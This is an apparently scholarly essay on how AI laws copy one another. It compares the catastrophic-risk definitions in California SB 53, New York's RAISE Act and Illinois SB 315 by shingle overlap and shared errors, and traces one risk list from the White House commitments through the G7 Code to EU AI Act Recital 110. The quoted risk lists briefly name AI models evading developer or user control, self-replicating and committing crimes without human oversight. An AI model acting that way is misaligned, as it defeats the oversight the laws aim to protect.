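The numbers are compatible. Even if all the bills that resembled a given model also resembled each other, the three groups in the ACLU and Brown study would contain only 108 matching pairs, less than 0.01% of the 1.6 million pairs in the collection. Some of those pairs are from a single state, since three of the nine Workday-like bills are from Illinois and two are from California. Linder and colleagues excluded same-state pairs from their tests, and a study that included them could easily mistake reintroduced bills for diffusion.

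A small cluster of copied laws can matter a great deal even when copying is rare overall. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2026) reports that states have enacted 150 AI laws, and describes Illinois's frontier AI law as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. Three laws that all matched one another would account for only 3 of the 11,175 pairs in a set of 150.

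Lawmakers have reason to copy definitions. Definitions determine whom and what a law covers, and companies that operate in several states prefer not to work with a different one in each. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy, describes a consensus among state, national and foreign lawmakers on defining AI. Two states with the same definition of "artificial intelligence" may both have taken it from a common source, so the match is weak evidence of contact between them.

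A definition can also determine much of a law's effect. According to The Record, one line of Workday's model appeared with very slight changes in bills in at least six states. It limited the rules to tools designed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in an important decision. Critics said this loophole was large enough to defeat the whole law. Pham and colleagues required ten sentences, so a bill that copied only this line would not have appeared in their results.

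Risk lists are often written as definitions, as SB 53's is. If states copy mostly definitions from one another, risk lists are among the parts of a frontier AI law most likely to have been copied. Matching risk lists should also be better evidence of copying than matching definitions of AI, because there are fewer old, widely used risk lists that two drafters could have found separately.

The standard procedures handle this kind of text badly. SB 53's list defines a term with the word "means" and contains none of the four expressions that Wilkerson and colleagues required, so their filter would discard a copy of the list unless the match extended into a neighbouring provision. A ten-sentence minimum would also exclude it. A researcher who removed boilerplate by heading might delete every section called "Definitions" before comparing the texts.

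For frontier AI instruments, it makes more sense to compare the risk definitions separately, clause by clause, with a low cut-off. This will produce more false matches, but the collection is small enough for someone to read every match and check it against older laws and standards to see whether the shared wording is only a stock phrase.

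## California's frontier AI law and its copies in New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. Journalists and lawyers have reported that New York copied California and that Illinois drew on both. The laws can therefore serve as ground truth for testing citation, text-reuse and timeline analysis.

The copying is easy to detect because New York reused whole sections. The harder questions are which version each state used, whether Illinois followed California or New York, and which bill was the source when their dates overlap.

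### How the laws came about

The first bill in this family of legislation was the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and required annual audits and a way to shut models down. Both houses passed it in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

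Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in January 2025. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, SB 53 at first kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster but left out the safety reporting duties. Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in New York on 5 March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). MultiState describes it as inspired by SB 1047. New York's legislature passed RAISE on 12 June. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September, by which time the bill had its own safety rules.

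New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had still not signed RAISE when Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reported in December that she had proposed replacing the whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. The report relied on two anonymous sources who had seen her edits, but later events support it. Hochul signed the original act on 19 December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendment, S8828, on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of S8828, repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, describes the new framework requirements as "copied" from California and the definition of a frontier model as "lifted nearly verbatim".

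Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) on 3 February 2026. In May she filed an amendment that replaced the entire text of another bill, SB 315, with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The Daily Herald reported that legislators had modelled the act on the California and New York bills. None of the texts shows what part industry support for uniform state laws played.

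A Massachusetts bill, S.2630, may also derive from California's law. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that the bill reproduces the text that California adopted. This match cannot serve as ground truth for the text-reuse methods, because matching wording is what they are supposed to detect. A statement from the bill's sponsor that the text came from California could serve as ground truth.

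### The definitions, clause by clause

Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* summarises the version of RAISE that passed in June 2025. That version appears in the table between the two California texts.

| Element | SB 1047, "critical harm" | RAISE in June 2025, "critical harm" | SB 53, "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Mass casualties or, for some items, $500 million in damage | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
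| CBRN weapons | Creation or use | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattack | Attacks on critical infrastructure | No separate item | Any cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Crime by a model | Crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | Crimes with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight |
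| Loss of control | No separate item | No separate item | Evading the developer's or user's control |
| Other | Grave harms of similar severity | None | None |

S8828 and SB 315 match the SB 53 column on every line. They also repeat SB 53's three exclusions for publicly available information, lawful federal activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. After New York changed its text, Gluck compared the two states' laws again and called their definitions of catastrophic risk identical.

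The replacement also changed which risk categories New York names. In June 2025, its definition of critical harm covered CBRN weapons and crimes by a model. California's text added cyberattack and loss of control as separate items. New York would now add one to a count of states that name loss of control, but the wording is not evidence that its legislators weighed that risk themselves.

New York's findings repeat California's sentence about catastrophic risks but leave out its three examples: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Illinois's SB 315 has no findings. Someone who coded only the findings would record three risk categories for California and none for the other two states, even though all three laws contain the full list in their definitions.

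### Shingle overlap

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk twice, once in the Business and Professions Code and once in the Labor Code. The scores below leave out the exclusions and clause numbers, and count a hyphenated word as one word. The Business and Professions Code definition and New York's definition each have 126 five-word shingles, and they share 112.

| First text | Second text | Shared shingles | Jaccard similarity | Containment of the first in the second | Jaccard with numbers in one form |
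|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Business and Professions Code | New York | 112 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| SB 53, Labor Code | New York | 94 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SB 53, Business and Professions Code | Illinois | 115 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| New York | Illinois | 114 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

New York's wording differs from that of California's Business and Professions Code in only three small ways. It has "fifty" instead of "50", omits the figure in brackets after "one billion dollars", and puts "or" before the last item in the list. With ten-word shingles, these edits lower the Jaccard similarity to 0.64, so a cut-off of 0.7 would miss one of the best-documented cases of copying in AI law.

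SB 1047 shares only five of SB 53's 126 shingles. Four come from the phrase "of a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon", and the fifth is "human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Wiener sponsored both bills, and Gluck calls SB 1047 a prior version of SB 53, so a low score does not rule out that one bill was based on another. The connection is clearer in other parts of the bills, since both open by praising California's lead in AI and its "remarkable public and private universities", and both contain nearly the same plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster.

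The New York and Illinois definitions match perfectly once the numbers are in the same form, but this does not show that Illinois copied New York. Both differ from California's version by one word, the "or" before the last item. California ends each item with a full stop, while New York and Illinois use semicolons, so drafters in both states would have added the "or" even if they had worked separately from California's text. Illinois is slightly closer to California in the unadjusted scores, but only because of how each state writes numbers.

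### Which California definition New York copied

The small differences between SB 53's two definitions make it possible to identify which one New York used. The Labor Code wording below is from Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*.

| Business and Professions Code | Labor Code | New York |
|---|---|---|
| "frontier model" | "foundation model" | "frontier model" |
| "if the conduct had been committed by a human" | "if committed by a human" | "if the conduct had been committed by a human" |
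| Excludes some harm "if" the model did not materially contribute | Excludes it "where" the model did not | "if" |

New York and Illinois both match the Business and Professions Code on all three points. The phrase "the conduct had been" is stronger evidence of the source than the word "frontier". A drafter who started from the Labor Code could have changed "foundation" to "frontier" to fit the rest of the law, but would have had little reason to add "the conduct had been" and would be unlikely to add exactly those words by chance.

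The shorter phrase, "if committed by a human", is also in SB 1047, so the Labor Code may retain wording from an earlier stage of California's drafting. That would fit MultiState's report that SB 53 had whistleblower protections before it had safety reporting duties. SB 53's intermediate versions could confirm or rule this out. The phrase also appears in Gluck's summary of the June RAISE text, so the longer wording in S8828 is further evidence that New York copied California's new definition instead of revising its own.

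A variant wording is most useful for tracing copying when it has little legal effect, because later drafters then have little reason to change it. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. New York's law uses "handles" instead. Gluck thinks the difference may not be substantive, though "handles" could suggest slightly more emphasis on putting plans into practice. If a third state's law uses "handles", its drafters probably worked from New York's text.

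Deadlines are weaker evidence of which law a state copied. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. Another state might choose 72 hours because its legislators want faster reports, even if they started from California's law.

Number formats are even weaker evidence of which law Illinois copied. California mixes words and figures, with "50 people" and "30 days" but "three months" and "five years". New York writes all four numbers as words, and Illinois writes all four as figures. Illinois's drafters would therefore have written "50" whether they were copying California's "50" or New York's "fifty".

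Some apparent variants are only errors in the files. For example, 10^26 appears as "10º26" in the official New York text and as "1026" on the Illinois legislature's web page.

### The older line from SB 1047

The June 2025 version of RAISE drew on SB 1047 rather than SB 53. It used SB 1047's terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol", where SB 53 has "catastrophic risk" and "frontier AI framework". Like SB 1047 but unlike SB 53, it prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it applied to models that had cost more than $100 million to train.

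The definitions of a safety incident match even more closely. SB 1047's list includes a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and an item that begins "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape". Gluck's summary of the June text contains both phrases. Judging from Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, RAISE's record-keeping duty also came from SB 1047. Both bills required developers to keep records of their tests, detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, for five years after the model was no longer available.

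These matches are based partly on summaries by lawyers and policy analysts, so they cannot be used to calculate an exact shingle score. But they are too specific to be a coincidence, and they agree with MultiState's account of where RAISE came from.

Bores adapted the language he took. The June text replaced "mass casualties" with a figure of 100 people, doubled the damage threshold and dropped the separate item on cyberattacks. It also added a rule for knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one.

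Secondary accounts of the original RAISE Act differ on whistleblower protections. Cooley says that the act required annual audits and had a section protecting whistleblowers. Gluck lists whistleblower protections among the duties in SB 53 that went beyond the June version of RAISE. Cooley may have been describing the bill as introduced in March. Anyone tracing audit or whistleblower clauses through New York should use the text of a named version, because "original" could mean the March or the June one.

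S8828 removed most of this older text but kept one clause almost unchanged. Under SB 1047, the deadline for reporting an incident ran from the "developer learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has the full passage. The clause also appears in New York's June text and remains in S8828, along with the 72-hour deadline. SB 53 has neither. A researcher who collected only enacted laws would credit New York with wording that first appeared in a failed California bill.

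The definition of "person" in S8828 may also come from SB 1047. Both bills have the same long list of individuals, firms and other bodies, and SB 53 has no such definition. But definitions of "person" are often boilerplate, so this match is weak evidence by itself.

### California or New York as the source for Illinois

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using one regulatory template, with virtually identical definitions of catastrophic risk. The definitions are too similar to show which state Illinois followed, so the evidence has to come from the rest of the law.

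| Passage | California SB 53 | New York S8828 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a developer deals with ten subjects | "approaches" | "handles" | "approaches" |
| Trade secrets and security when officials share reports | "shall strongly consider" | "may consider, at its discretion" | "shall strongly consider" |
| Staff who may see reports on internal use | Those with a "specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" | Those with a "specific need to know" |
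| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Definition of "person" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure of a developer's owners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for a repeat violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

The Illinois law matches California's in the first four rows and New York's in the last four, so its drafters evidently used both. All three laws let developers send summaries of internal risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California's law, the developer must have "specified" the other schedule, while in New York's the developer must have "requested" it and the regulator "agreed upon" it. The Illinois sentence combines "specified" from California with "agreed upon" from New York.

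A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared policy, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. New York's section on ownership disclosure sets penalties for anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. The law defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "large frontier model". The Illinois General Assembly enacted the same undefined phrase in the same place. Illinois also changed New York's "required share" of administrative costs to a "required fee", but kept New York's term "assessment" in the penalty for failing to pay.

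The Illinois text adds one new error in the definition of "person". SB 1047 and S8828 list a "business trust", a kind of legal entity, but the Illinois text has "business, trust", with an extra comma that turns one item into two. If another state's bill has the same comma, Illinois is probably its source.

Illinois legislators seem to have started from California's text and added New York's provisions later. An earlier bill, SB3312, already had the short title of the final act and planned an "ILCompute". ILCompute's name and purpose suggest that it was modelled on California's CalCompute, which has no counterpart in New York's law. Another earlier bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4799*, took its title from California's act.

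Illinois's SB 315 also has material from the older SB 1047. Neither SB 53 nor S8828 requires independent audits, but SB 1047 would have required developers to retain an outside auditor "to perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". SB 315 uses the same 13 words. Both texts also require the auditor to assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel".

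The wording probably passed through at least one other document. SB 1047 has personnel "responsible for ensuring compliance", while the Illinois text has "responsible for such implementation", although nothing earlier in its list of audit contents mentions implementation. The word "such" seems to be left over from a document that did mention it earlier. That document may have been an early version of RAISE, if Cooley is right that this version required audits, or SB3261, an Illinois bill that also called for a third-party auditor, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan.

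### Dating the wording instead of the bill

New York's legislature first passed RAISE on 12 June 2025, but the act's current text is newer. New York's governor proposed substituting it after California's SB 53 had become law, and it took legal form in March 2026. If a researcher dated the current text to June 2025, New York's definition of catastrophic risk would appear 109 days before California enacted SB 53. The researcher would then naturally but wrongly conclude from the 112 shared shingles that California copied New York.

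A researcher who used only the June text, even with its correct date, would wrongly conclude that New York had not copied California, because that version has little in common with SB 53's definition. AGORA's entry for A6453 gives 19 December 2025 as the date of enactment. That date correctly falls after SB 53, but it belongs to the original act and not to the copied definition.

The other two laws have similar problems. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates the bill to 24 January 2025, before Bores introduced RAISE, but SB 315 was a different bill until Edly-Allen's amendment replaced its entire text in May 2026. SB 53 also dates from January 2025, but its safety reporting duties were added later.

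The direction of copying can also differ between passages. The June version of RAISE required an incident report to give the date, the reasons the event qualified as a safety incident, and a "short and plain statement" describing it. SB 53 lists the same three items in the same order and adds a fourth, whether the incident involved internal use of a model. SB 1047's reporting clause has no such list. "Short and plain statement" is a stock phrase in American court rules, but the order of the items is harder to explain by chance. California's legislators added their reporting rules after March 2025, so they may have taken this list from New York before New York took their definition of catastrophic risk.

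## Tracing one risk list from the White House to the EU AI Act

Journalists and lawyers had already reported that New York copied California's law, so comparing the two texts was mainly a test of the methods. There are no such reports about Recital 110 of the EU AI Act, which lists risks from general-purpose AI models. Its drafters attributed the list to "international approaches" without naming any, but the wording suggests that the list passed from the White House to the G7 and then to the EU.

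The oldest text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023. It lists subjects for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed on 30 October 2023, with eleven voluntary actions and a longer list of risks to look for in testing. The EU AI Act instead uses the list to explain what "systemic risks" a general-purpose model could pose. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online.

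### The passages side by side

The last column below follows the European Commission's *Recital 110*, an official online copy.

| Passage | White House, July 2023 | Changes in the G7 Code | Changes in recital 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bio, chemical and radiological risks; "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | Adds nuclear risks and "non-state actors"; loses the comma after "design" | Keeps nuclear risks and the missing comma; drops "non-state actors" |
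| Cyber capabilities | How systems can "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use"; a caveat about defensive uses | Adds "offensive"; replaces "aid" with "enable"; keeps the caveat | Keeps "offensive" and "enable" (as "enabled"); drops the caveat |
| Physical systems | "system interaction and tool use, including the capacity to control physical systems" | Adds health and safety, "for example" and critical infrastructure | Keeps "for example" and critical infrastructure; drops health and safety |
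| Self-replication | "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves" | "Risks from models of making copies of themselves"; adds "training other models" | None |
| Other risks | Bias and discrimination | Adds privacy, disinformation, democratic values and a "chain reaction" | Keeps all of these in shorter form |

The recital opens with an item about misuse and control that is not on the G7's list, then includes all seven of the G7's items in the same order.

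The G7's drafters almost certainly worked from the White House list. The two passages on cyber capabilities share 27 consecutive words, including the whole caveat about defensive uses. Outside the list, both documents call for an "insider threat detection program consistent with protections provided for" a company's most valuable intellectual property.

The Code also has a leftover phrase that makes proper sense only in the older White House text. The G7 presented the Code as voluntary guidance, and most of its sentences set out what organisations "should" do. Yet a sentence just after the risk list refers to "organizations making these commitments". The White House text has "companies making this commitment" at the same point, which accurately describes its signatories.

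Outside evidence also supports this link. In July the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code "builds on existing commitments, like those made at the White House in July".

It is harder to tell whether the EU's drafters used the Code or went back to the White House text, but counting five-word shingles clause by clause gives a fairly clear answer.

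| Clause of recital 110 | Shingles in the clause | Shared with the G7 Code | Shared with the White House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 22 | 11 | 6 |
| Cyber capabilities | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Physical systems | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Self-replication | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 41 | 14 |

The Code contains 66% of the recital's shingles, and the White House text contains 23%. The Code also contains all 14 shingles that the recital shares with the White House text, so the overlap in these clauses could have arisen without the EU's drafters looking at the White House text.

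The count misses one of the most useful clues, however. With the punctuation stripped, "design, acquisition" and "design acquisition" come out the same.

### Shared errors and family trees

Scholars of ancient and medieval literature have long faced a similar problem. Many old works survive only in handwritten copies, each with its own mistakes. In *textual criticism*, scholars compare the differences between copies to work out which descends from which.

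Its central rule is that shared errors are better evidence of descent than shared correct wording. Two copies can agree on a correct word because both scribes copied faithfully, perhaps from different manuscripts. This rule applied to the undefined "large frontier model" in the New York and Illinois laws. Odd wording that is not strictly wrong can be as useful as an error.

Suppose text A has an error where an older text is correct, and text B has the error too. Either B's drafter copied A or B's drafter copied the older text and made the same mistake independently. The evidence for copying A is the ratio

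$$R = \frac{P(\text{error in B} \mid \text{B copied A})}{P(\text{error in B} \mid \text{B copied the older text})}$$

If a copyist leaves such an error alone 90% of the time and would make it independently 1% of the time, R is 0.9/0.01, so the shared error multiplies the odds in favour of A by 90. For a correct word that is in all three texts, both probabilities are close to 1, so R is about 1 and the word provides almost no evidence for or against A. These percentages are invented, and in practice the 1% is more open to dispute because some mistakes are much easier to make than others.

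An error can also rule out a source. If A has lost a phrase that B still has, and B's drafter could not have guessed it, then the drafter copied it from something other than A.

Textual critics draw the result as a family tree, or *stemma*. Three texts have nine possible stemmas if one is the original and each of the others has a single source among the three. Here the dates leave only two. In both, the G7's drafters used the White House text. The EU's drafters used the G7 Code in one and the White House text in the other.

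### The missing comma and other odd readings

The official texts confirm that the comma is missing from the later versions. The White House text has "design, acquisition", while the copy of the Code on the Japanese foreign ministry's website and the Commission's copy of the recital both have "design acquisition". A separate copy of the recital, ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*, also lacks the comma, so a typing error at the Commission is an unlikely explanation.

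On its own, though, a missing comma is modest evidence. Commas are easy to drop, so two people copying the White House text might both drop this one. "Design acquisition" can also be read as acquiring weapon designs, so an editor could miss the error.

Other oddities are harder to explain by chance. The Code and the recital both refer to "risks from models of making copies of themselves", an awkward word order that the White House text does not have. Both also warn of a chain reaction that could affect "an entire domain activity", presumably a slip for "domain of activity". The White House list does not include that item, so the EU's drafters could not have taken it from there.

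The recital's clause on weapons refers to lowering barriers to entry, "including for weapons development". The word "including" is strange because the clause mentions no other barriers. The Code has "including for non-state actors, for weapons development", and removing "non-state actors, for" leaves the recital's phrase. An EU drafter's eye may have skipped from the first "for" to the second, a common error among scribes. The drafter may equally have cut "non-state actors" on purpose and left "including" behind. In either case, the source must have had the longer phrase, which the White House text lacks.

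The recital also has a mistake of its own. Its cyber clause describes "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled", with no "which" after "ways in". The Code has the grammatical "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". Somebody seems to have deleted "which" along with "systems can enable" when making the clause passive.

The cut probably had a legal reason. This part of the Act regulates AI *models*, whereas the Code mostly concerns AI *systems*. In these clauses, the EU's drafters removed "system" and "systems" wherever the words referred to AI, so "system interaction" became "interaction". They kept "physical systems", which does not refer to AI. Small edits with a shared purpose are what we would expect if the drafters were adapting an existing text.

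Translations of the Act are a further check. EU law exists in 24 equally authentic languages, and a translator working from the English had to decide whether "design acquisition" was one thing or two. Listing design and acquisition separately would suggest that the translator had repaired the phrase, while "acquisition of designs" would show that the lost comma had changed what the law appears to cover. Neither would count against copying, because the translation would have come after the English drafting.

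### A leaked draft and a second source

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft from the last days of the negotiations, brings the recital even closer to the Code. Its file name is dated 6 December 2023. The draft was leaked, but press reports from that week give some support to its authenticity. Reuters journalists Coulter, Mukherjee and Foo described a leaked proposal that exempted free and open-source software, with exceptions such as high-risk uses. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relays a report of a compromise with a threshold of 10^25 operations. The draft contains both that threshold and the open-source exemption with its exceptions.

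The draft's list already lacks the comma and the "which", and has "domain activity". The Code lists risks to which organisations "devote attention". The draft keeps that verb in "the need to devote attention", but the Act has "the need to pay attention". The White House wording was "give significant attention".

Another slip in the draft may be left over from a deleted citation. The sentence that introduces the list begins "international approaches such have so far identified". The stray "such" would fit an earlier wording like "international approaches such as the G7 Code", from which the drafters deleted the name, though this is a guess. Software that looks for references would find none in the Act.

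Between December and publication, editors removed the stray "such" and corrected "it's" to "its" earlier in the same recital. After Parliament's vote in March 2024, the Act still faced a final check by lawyer-linguists, as EUbusiness (2024) reported. The published text still lacks the comma and the "which", and it still contains "domain activity".

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, helps date the list's arrival. It has a compromise text on general-purpose models but no recital with these risks. The list may still be a little older than 6 December, because the leaked draft refers to a previous Commission version, "v2". The draft marks its changes from v2 in bold, but converting it to plain text would remove the bold.

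The recital's opening item, on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", matches the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the AI Safety Summit in early November 2023. The recital shares 15 consecutive words with the declaration's sentence, as the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes it. The item comes from neither the White House nor the G7.

The EU's drafters probably had a copy of the declaration by late November. The declaration describes frontier models as ones that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The Council's note of 28 November defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models.

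Textual critics call this mixing of sources *contamination*. It is a problem for them because a simple family tree gives each text only one parent, and the German scholar Paul Maas warned that there was no remedy for it. In the recital it is easy to spot because the words borrowed from Bletchley appear together at the start of the list. Those words also matter for counting risk categories. The White House list includes self-replication but has no general item on losing control of AI, so that category entered the EU's list by a different route from weapons and cyberattack.

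### The most probable tree and its rivals

Putting the odd readings and the dates together gives this tree:

```
White House commitments (July 2023)
              |
    G7 Code (October 2023)      Bletchley Declaration (November 2023)
              |                               |
              +---------------+---------------+
                              |
            Commission draft (6 December 2023)
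                              |
              Recital 110 of the AI Act (2024)
```

The EU's drafters had easy access to the Code. The European Commission published it on its website the day it was released, under the title *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023). The Commission also guided the deal on general-purpose models, alongside proposals from Spain's Council presidency, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*.

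The tree shows only surviving texts, and some of its lines may pass through texts that are missing from it. The most serious alternative is that Commission officials took the list from an unseen working draft of the Code that already lacked the comma. The Code and the recital would then both derive from that draft. Any such draft must have been close to the final text, since it would need "non-state actors", "domain activity" and the other shared oddities. Officials could have had access to one, because Reuters' *G7 to agree AI code of conduct for companies* reports that the EU took part in the Hiroshima process from its start in May 2023. Reuters also saw the Code before the leaders agreed it, and in the statement that welcomed the Code, the G7 (2023) leaders mentioned earlier work by their ministers, including a statement of 7 September.

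More than one version of the finished Code also circulated. An English copy of the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) on an Italian banking-law website omits "Hiroshima Process" from its opening words, while the Japanese ministry's copy includes it. Five days before the date on the leaked EU draft, G7 digital ministers endorsed a wider package that included the Code (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*). The EU's drafters might have copied the Code from any of these sources, but their choice would make little difference to the tree unless the list differed between versions.

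The borrowing may also have been less one-sided than the arrows suggest. The EU took part in the Hiroshima process, so its officials may have written some of the G7's additions and then reused their own words in the AI Act. "Domain activity" looks a little like a literal translation of the French *domaine d'activité*, which could have come from an official from Brussels, Paris or Ottawa. We can tell from the texts that the chain-reaction item was in the Code before it was in the recital, but not who thought of it.

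The July commitments may not be the G7's exact source. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second round on 12 September 2023. If the September list shares wording with the Code that the July list lacks, it would replace the July list at the top of the tree.

The White House may not have invented its list either. Companies helped to shape the commitments that they would have to sign. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* lists weapons proliferation, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviours and interactions with other systems among the headings of OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, a public account of the model's risks published in March 2023. These subjects are close to the White House's, but similar headings are much weaker evidence of copying than a shared mistake.

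The odd readings fairly firmly rule out a tree in which the EU's drafters worked only from the White House text. They also make it very unlikely that the drafters arrived at the list independently.

### The same dangers in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 came out on the same day as the G7 Code. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers some of the same dangers as the July commitments, but in different words. The order also contains a second, less familiar list of four subjects. Until new federal guidance on testing was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming on those subjects. Both passages are in the Federal Register.

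| Subject | July commitments | Order's definition | Order's testing clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "lower barriers to entry" | "lowering the barrier of entry" | "lowering the barrier to entry" |
| Cyber capabilities | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation" | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | "the discovery of software vulnerabilities" |
| Tools and physical systems | "control physical systems" | None | "influence real or virtual events" |
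| Self-replication | "self-replicate" | None | "self-replication or propagation" |
| Evading human control | None | "evasion of human control or oversight" | None |

The definition shares no five-word sequence with the commitments' list. Sentence embeddings should still pair the two weapons items and the two cyber items, and might loosely match evading human control with self-replication. These matches would correctly indicate similar meaning.

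An embedding match would not show where the definition came from, because embeddings also match independent statements of the same idea. The definition's items should also pair with those in the Code, in recital 110 and in SB 53, which became law almost two years later. Looking for shared errors doesn't help either, because a drafter who rewrites a sentence usually removes its mistakes.

The wording overlaps slightly. The commitments have "development, design, acquisition, or use" and the definition has "design, synthesize, acquire, or use", so both list design, acquisition and use in the same order. But someone getting a weapon would also follow that order, so two drafters could easily use it without copying.

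The definition may still derive from the commitments. The same administration issued both texts about three months apart, and the order's drafters surely knew of the earlier list. But that knowledge doesn't establish that they built the definition from it.

The testing clause is more likely to derive from the July commitments. It lists their first four subjects in the same order, also as things to look for when red-teaming. Four subjects can be ordered in 24 ways, and it is not obvious why anyone would put tool use third and self-replication fourth without an earlier text to follow. The clause and the Code also both mention "non-state actors", which the July commitments do not. American officials may have carried the phrase from one of these texts to the other, but both were published on the same day, so their dates don't show which text had it first. Both sets of drafters could also have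 known the phrase already, since it is common in arms control.

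## Ordering documents in time

When two documents have different dates, their order can rule out some histories, because nobody can copy a text that does not yet exist in any form. Unpublished drafts make this rule hard to apply. Suppose that a passage in document A first existed on date $s_A$, and that the drafters of document B finished the matching passage on date $f_B$. B's drafters can have used A only if

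$$s_A < f_B$$

Researchers usually have only publication dates, which can be months after the documents were written. Even if document A was published after document B, B may have drawn on an unpublished draft of A. To rule this out, researchers need evidence about A's drafts, or a gap between the publication dates so long that a draft of A could not plausibly have existed when B was written.

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, on 19 September 2023. It gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" as an example of catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, also uses "hundreds of billions of dollars", and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds the death or grave injury of "thousands of people". OpenAI could have taken this scale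 from Anthropic, but Anthropic could have taken it from OpenAI's framework only by seeing a draft three months before publication. Both companies could also have used a common source, or the similarity could be a coincidence, since both figures are round.

### Which date to use

A policy document has separate dates for drafting, circulation, publication, adoption and entry into force. The order of two documents can depend on which of these dates a researcher uses.

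Publication dates can give the wrong order of influence, as they do for Anthropic's first policy. ARC Evals, now called METR, published its own proposal for responsible scaling policies on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy took effect. But Anthropic had described its commitments as in the spirit of a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals" and thanked the group for its advice, so the idea had passed from ARC Evals to Anthropic.

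OpenAI's risk categories are also older than its framework. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI reported that outside testers had examined GPT-4 for cyber risk, tool use, self-replication and help with CBRN weapons before its release in March 2023. Anthropic published its framework three months before OpenAI did, but at least six months after OpenAI's tests. Anthropic may have run similar tests early too.

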